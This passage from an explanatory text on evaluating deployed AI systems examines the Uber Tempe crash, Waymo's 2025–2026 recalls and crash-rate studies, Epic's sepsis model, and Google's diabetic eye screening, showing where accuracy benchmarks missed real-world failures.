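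The software gave each detected object a class, which determined its initial prediction of what the object would do. For example, it generally predicted that a vehicle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane. It then refined the prediction with the object's tracking history, the record of where the object had been. Whenever the class changed, however, the software discarded the history and started again. It assigned no expected behavior to the class "other" and treated those objects as stationary.

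| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | other | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the lane to the left of the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | switches between vehicle and other | switches between the left lane and stationary |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the left lane |
| 1.5 | other | stationary, partly in the car's lane |
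| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane |

Herzberg was walking across the road all this time. Her successive positions would have shown that she was moving towards the car's lane, but the software kept deleting them.

The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then held back the brakes for one second. Uber had built in this delay, which it called action suppression, because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for nothing. The operator was supposed to take over during the delay, but the car gave her no warning. After that second, the software could no longer prevent the collision within its braking limits. Uber had designed it not to brake hard in that case, so it sounded an alert and began to slow gently. The car hit Herzberg at 63 km/h.

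The late recognition probably mattered more than the delay. Uber's limits allowed a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared, building up by at most 5 metres per second squared each second. Full braking therefore took 1.4 seconds to reach, longer than the 1.2 seconds left before impact. At 2.5 seconds before impact, when the software had briefly settled on "bicycle", the car was about 48 metres away, going by its recorded speeds. It needed about 42 metres to stop within the same limits, so a correct path prediction at that moment would have come just early enough for it to stop in time.

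A per-frame score would have recorded the classification errors if the benchmark counts a box only when its class is right. Herzberg would then have been scored as a miss in every frame. If the benchmark ignores classes, she would have counted as detected for most of the 5.6 seconds, whatever class the software assigned her.

A tracking score might also have registered the lost history, as an identity switch each time the software treated the pedestrian as a new object. Suppose it processed ten frames a second, 56 in all, and changed her class eight times. MOTA for her alone would be 1 − 8 ÷ 56, or a respectable 0.86, and in a dataset with thousands of other boxes the eight switches would barely affect the score. MOTA also would not measure how each switch affected her predicted path. The one-second delay came after perception, so no detection or tracking score could have included it. A closed-loop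 test with someone crossing away from a crosswalk would have covered perception, path prediction and the delay together. The NTSB found that Uber's design made no allowance for jaywalking, which means a criterion was missing, a different problem from a low score on an existing one.

The NTSB named the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone, not a fault in the model or software. It listed Uber's weak risk assessment and supervision among the contributing factors. The operator had spent 34% of the driving time looking down, including five of the last six seconds. Uber's system switched off the Volvo's own emergency brake whenever it was in control. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements with that brake enabled. The simulated car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 16 km/h in the other three, although the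 simulation assumed perfect sensors.

Earlier experience on the road gave little warning. Uber's test cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. In 33 of 37 earlier crashes and incidents in autonomous mode, another vehicle hit Uber's, and none of the 37 involved hitting a pedestrian. But by the rule of three, even 50,000 trips without such a collision are compatible with a rate as high as one in every 17,000 trips, and on many of those trips nobody will have crossed the road in the dark.

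Uber afterwards changed the software so that it keeps an object's history when it reclassifies the object, and brakes as hard as it is allowed to even when braking can only soften the impact. The company told investigators that the new version would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact (Fortune, 2019). That is plausible, since the sensors had detected the pedestrian by then. But the engineers had studied this scene more closely than any other, so the test gives little evidence of how the software would handle scenes they hadn't yet encountered.

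### Waymo's recalls

A US manufacturer that finds a vehicle safety defect must report it to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), even if a software update can fix it. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, filed five such reports between December 2025 and November 2026.

| Date of report | Vehicles | What the cars did | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 3,067 | drove on while a school bus still had its stop signals out | software |
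| May 2026 | 3,791 | slowed but did not stop for a flooded road | limits on where and when the cars drive, with a final remedy to follow |
| July 2026 | 3,871 | drove into freeway construction zones | software and changes to operations |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | drove in closed freeway lanes | no freeway trips until a remedy is ready |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | drove on after losing sight of an officer directing traffic | software |

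The flood is the clearest case of a correct detection followed by a wrong action. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes how, in April 2026, an empty car on a road with a 64 km/h limit detected water that might be too deep to cross, but continued at reduced speed. A detection benchmark would have scored the detection as correct. Waymo narrowed the operational design domain the same day, using weather controls and map changes to keep cars away from fast roads that might flood.

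NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes an integration failure. Waymo's cars already had a feature that keeps them from blocking priority vehicles such as buses. In August 2025, Waymo released software with a new method for predicting what other road users intend to do. Based on these predictions, the older feature could treat a car waiting for a school bus as blocking it, and the car could then drive past the bus with the stop arm still out. Each part could have passed a test on its own, because the failure arose from how the older feature used the new predictions. Waymo found the first case on 22 September and finished updating the fleet on 17 November. It knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

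The construction-zone events are another example of correlated errors, this time across a fleet. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists 13 events on three days. One car drove past ramp closure signs in Phoenix on 11 April 2026, and five did so on 19 April. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. Waymo says the software did not recognise the zone, or gave more weight to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. Human drivers make mistakes more or less independently, but thousands of these cars run the same software, so a closure that confuses one may well confuse the next.

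In May 2026 a car stopped when an officer told it to, then lost sight of him behind crossing traffic, moved off and collided with another vehicle, according to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026), a car-news site's summary of the filing. As in the Tempe crash, the system dropped information it had already had. A per-frame score could not penalise this either, since there is no box to draw around an officer the camera cannot see.

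### After the fixes

Waymo installed the construction-zone update on all its driverless cars by the end of June 2026. AutoSpies counts eight incidents in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* reports that California's vehicle regulator then called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" and banned them from the state's freeways. Waymo stopped freeway trips across the US. It says nobody was hurt and there were no collisions, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. The new recall covers Waymo's entire driverless fleet (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

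The school-bus fix is also in doubt. NHTSA opened an inquiry into it in November 2026 because most of the known violations happened after Waymo said the update was complete. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March, as reported in The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

At least one of the later violations had a different cause. In January 2026 a Waymo car in Austin stopped correctly for a school bus and sent a query to a remote assistant, a person who advises the cars from a distance, about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account, adds that five other vehicles passed the same bus. This incident should not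 be counted as a model error, but it also does not show that the update worked.

Incident counts also depend on how well violations are recorded. The Austin bus had cameras that film vehicles passing its stop arm, and the city's school district documented 19 violations by Waymo cars. In a district without cameras, most would probably go unnoticed. When NHTSA opened its first investigation in October 2025, it considered earlier, unreported incidents likely because the fleet was driving about two million miles a week. At that mileage, the 12 citations over seven weeks in Waymo's report amount to roughly one per 1.2 million miles. An engineer needs the rate per encounter with a stopped school bus, but the report doesn't give the number of encounters.

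### Crash rates compared with human drivers

Recalls cover only what went wrong, so they can make a good driver look bad. A crash-rate study also counts the miles driven without a crash. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), who work for Waymo, published a peer-reviewed study of this kind, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*, in *Traffic Injury Prevention*. They divided the crashes that Waymo has to report to NHTSA by the miles its cars drove without anyone at the wheel up to January 2025, and compared the result with the rate of police-reported crashes among human drivers in the same areas. They corrected the human figures for injuries that nobody reports to the police and because Waymo drives more in some parts of a city than in others.

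Waymo's cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than the human benchmark, 82% fewer that injured cyclists and 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections. The pedestrian figure is the source of Waymo's claim of "twelve times fewer" pedestrian injury crashes, which Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025) quotes. Crashes with a suspected serious injury were 85% rarer (95% confidence interval 39% to 99%). An analysis by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re also found 92% fewer injury insurance claims over 25.3 million miles than for human drivers.

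This is good evidence that the cars cause less harm than average drivers on the streets where they were tested. Waymo's involvement in both studies is a reason for caution, but the crash reports are public, and the differences are too large for small errors in the benchmark to explain. The human average includes drunk and exhausted drivers, so the cars' advantage over sober, attentive drivers would be smaller.

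The result doesn't apply to all of the fleet's later driving. The human benchmark was for surface streets, so the study doesn't show that the freeway driving that led to two of the recalls was safe. The mileage data also ended seven months before the software release that caused the school-bus problem, and miles driven with older software are only partial evidence of a new version's safety.

The study also cannot show much about deaths. About 1.3 people die in US traffic for every 100 million vehicle miles, and Waymo passed 100 million miles in July 2025. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would, on average, have been involved in about one death by then, and could easily have had none.

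The crash rates and the recalls are consistent with each other. Driving past a stopped school bus rarely causes a collision, so a car could do it routinely for years and still have an excellent crash rate. A regulator who waited for the crash rate to rise would not discover the defect until a child had been injured.

### A sepsis alarm at a Michigan hospital

Medicine allows a more direct comparison between a developer's figures and a model's performance in use, because hospitals keep records of every patient, not only those for whom something went wrong. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and doctors can save more patients if they treat it early. Epic, which makes hospital record systems, supplies a model that calculates each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

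Epic reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model. The AUC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so guessing gives 0.5. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021), Wong, Otles and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays and found an AUC of 0.63.

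At a threshold within the range Epic recommended, the model would have raised an alarm in 6,971 stays, or 18% of the total. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays, and the model caught 843 of these, a sensitivity of 33%. Staff would have had to check about eight patients with alarms for each one with sepsis. Doctors had already started treating many of the 843. The model found only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time. That is one for every 38 patients with an alarm, and few nurses would keep taking such an alarm seriously.

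Epic objected that the researchers had not tuned the threshold to their hospital. Tuning could have reduced the alarms or raised the sensitivity, but not both, and it cannot change the AUC, which covers all thresholds. The gap probably arose partly because Epic had used billing codes to identify sepsis, whereas Wong and colleagues used clinical criteria.

In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024), Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, also at Michigan, suggest another reason. When they excluded predictions made after doctors had shown signs of suspecting sepsis, such as ordering a blood culture, the model did about as well as guessing. It had apparently learned to recognise doctors' suspicions, which predict sepsis very well in a test on old records but are useless as an early warning. Like a driving model that scores well with blank camera images, it relied on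 the wrong input. Epic has since revised the model and advises hospitals to train it on their own patients' data.

Other sepsis alarms have done better, in studies that measured deaths instead of predictions. Adams, Henry and colleagues (2022) followed a system called TREWS in five hospitals. Mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower among patients whose alarm a clinician confirmed within three hours than among those whose alarm was not confirmed in that time. Staff who respond quickly may also give better care in other ways, which could explain part of the difference. Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024) studied two emergency departments in San Diego before and after they introduced a neural network called COMPOSER, and found that mortality from sepsis fell by 1.9 percentage points. A before-and-after comparison can't rule out that other changes in the same period contributed to the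 fall.

The best-designed trial of a sepsis alarm did not use machine learning. Arabi and colleagues (2025), in *Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards*, switched on an alarm in 45 Saudi wards in random order. It went off when a patient had any two of fast breathing, low blood pressure and confusion. Among about 60,000 patients, the risk of dying in hospital within 90 days was 15% lower with the alarm on. Few researchers would expect this rule to top a ranking by AUC, but an alarm's effect on patients depends heavily on whether staff act on it, which accuracy scores don't measure.

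### Eye screening in Thailand

Diabetes can damage the retina and lead to blindness, and Thailand has too few specialists to examine everyone at risk. Nurses photograph patients' eyes and send the pictures to a specialist, whose answer could take up to ten weeks. Google developed a neural network that grades a photograph within minutes.

Raumviboonsuk, Krause and colleagues (2019) tested the system on 25,326 photographs from the Thai national screening programme. It detected 97% of cases that needed a referral (its sensitivity), compared with 74% for the programme's human graders. It correctly cleared 96% of healthy cases (its specificity), slightly below the graders' 98%. However, the test included only photographs that the researchers had judged good enough to grade.

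Beede, Baylor and colleagues at Google then watched nurses use the system in 11 clinics and reported what they found in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (2020). In the first six months, the system rejected 393 of 1,838 photographs (21%) as too poor to grade. Darkness widens the pupils and makes photographs clearer, but only two clinics had a room that staff could darken properly. A rejected photograph meant a referral to a specialist, often in another town, even when the nurse could see nothing wrong with the eye. Nurses spent time retaking pictures, and some of them discouraged patients from taking part because the trip to a specialist might be unnecessary.

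The clinics also had to upload the photographs over their internet connections. In some places an upload took more than a minute, so queues grew, and one connection failed for two hours during a screening session. The neural network's computing time hardly mattered. A timing criterion for this system would have had to measure the time from when the nurse took the photograph to when the patient got a result.

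The system rejected photographs because Google had deliberately set a high standard for image quality. Declining to grade a blurred photograph is safer than guessing. But the earlier test had excluded the photographs that caused the trouble, so nobody could have predicted the extra referrals from its sensitivity and specificity. As in the trial of chatbots with the public, the problem appeared only when ordinary users took part in the test.

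The system remained accurate in a prospective study at nine Thai clinics, where Ruamviboonsuk, Tiwari and colleagues (2022) used it to screen 7,651 patients while specialists checked its answers. For sight-threatening disease, its sensitivity was 91% and its specificity 95%, about as good as or slightly better than the specialists who reviewed the same pictures. Staff referred almost a third of the patients, for reasons including disease, unusable photographs and poor eyesight.

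Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025) report on much wider use in India, where clinics had screened more than 600,000 people with Google's system. In *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, specialists regraded the photographs of about 4,500 of these patients and found that the system had a sensitivity of 97% and a specificity of 96% for severe disease. Regrading a small sample of routine cases is a cheap way to keep checking a component after deployment. It catches misses that no user would report, because patients whom the system wrongly clears go home unaware of their disease. Researchers would have to follow patients for years and compare them with unscreened people to find out how many kept their sight because of the screening.
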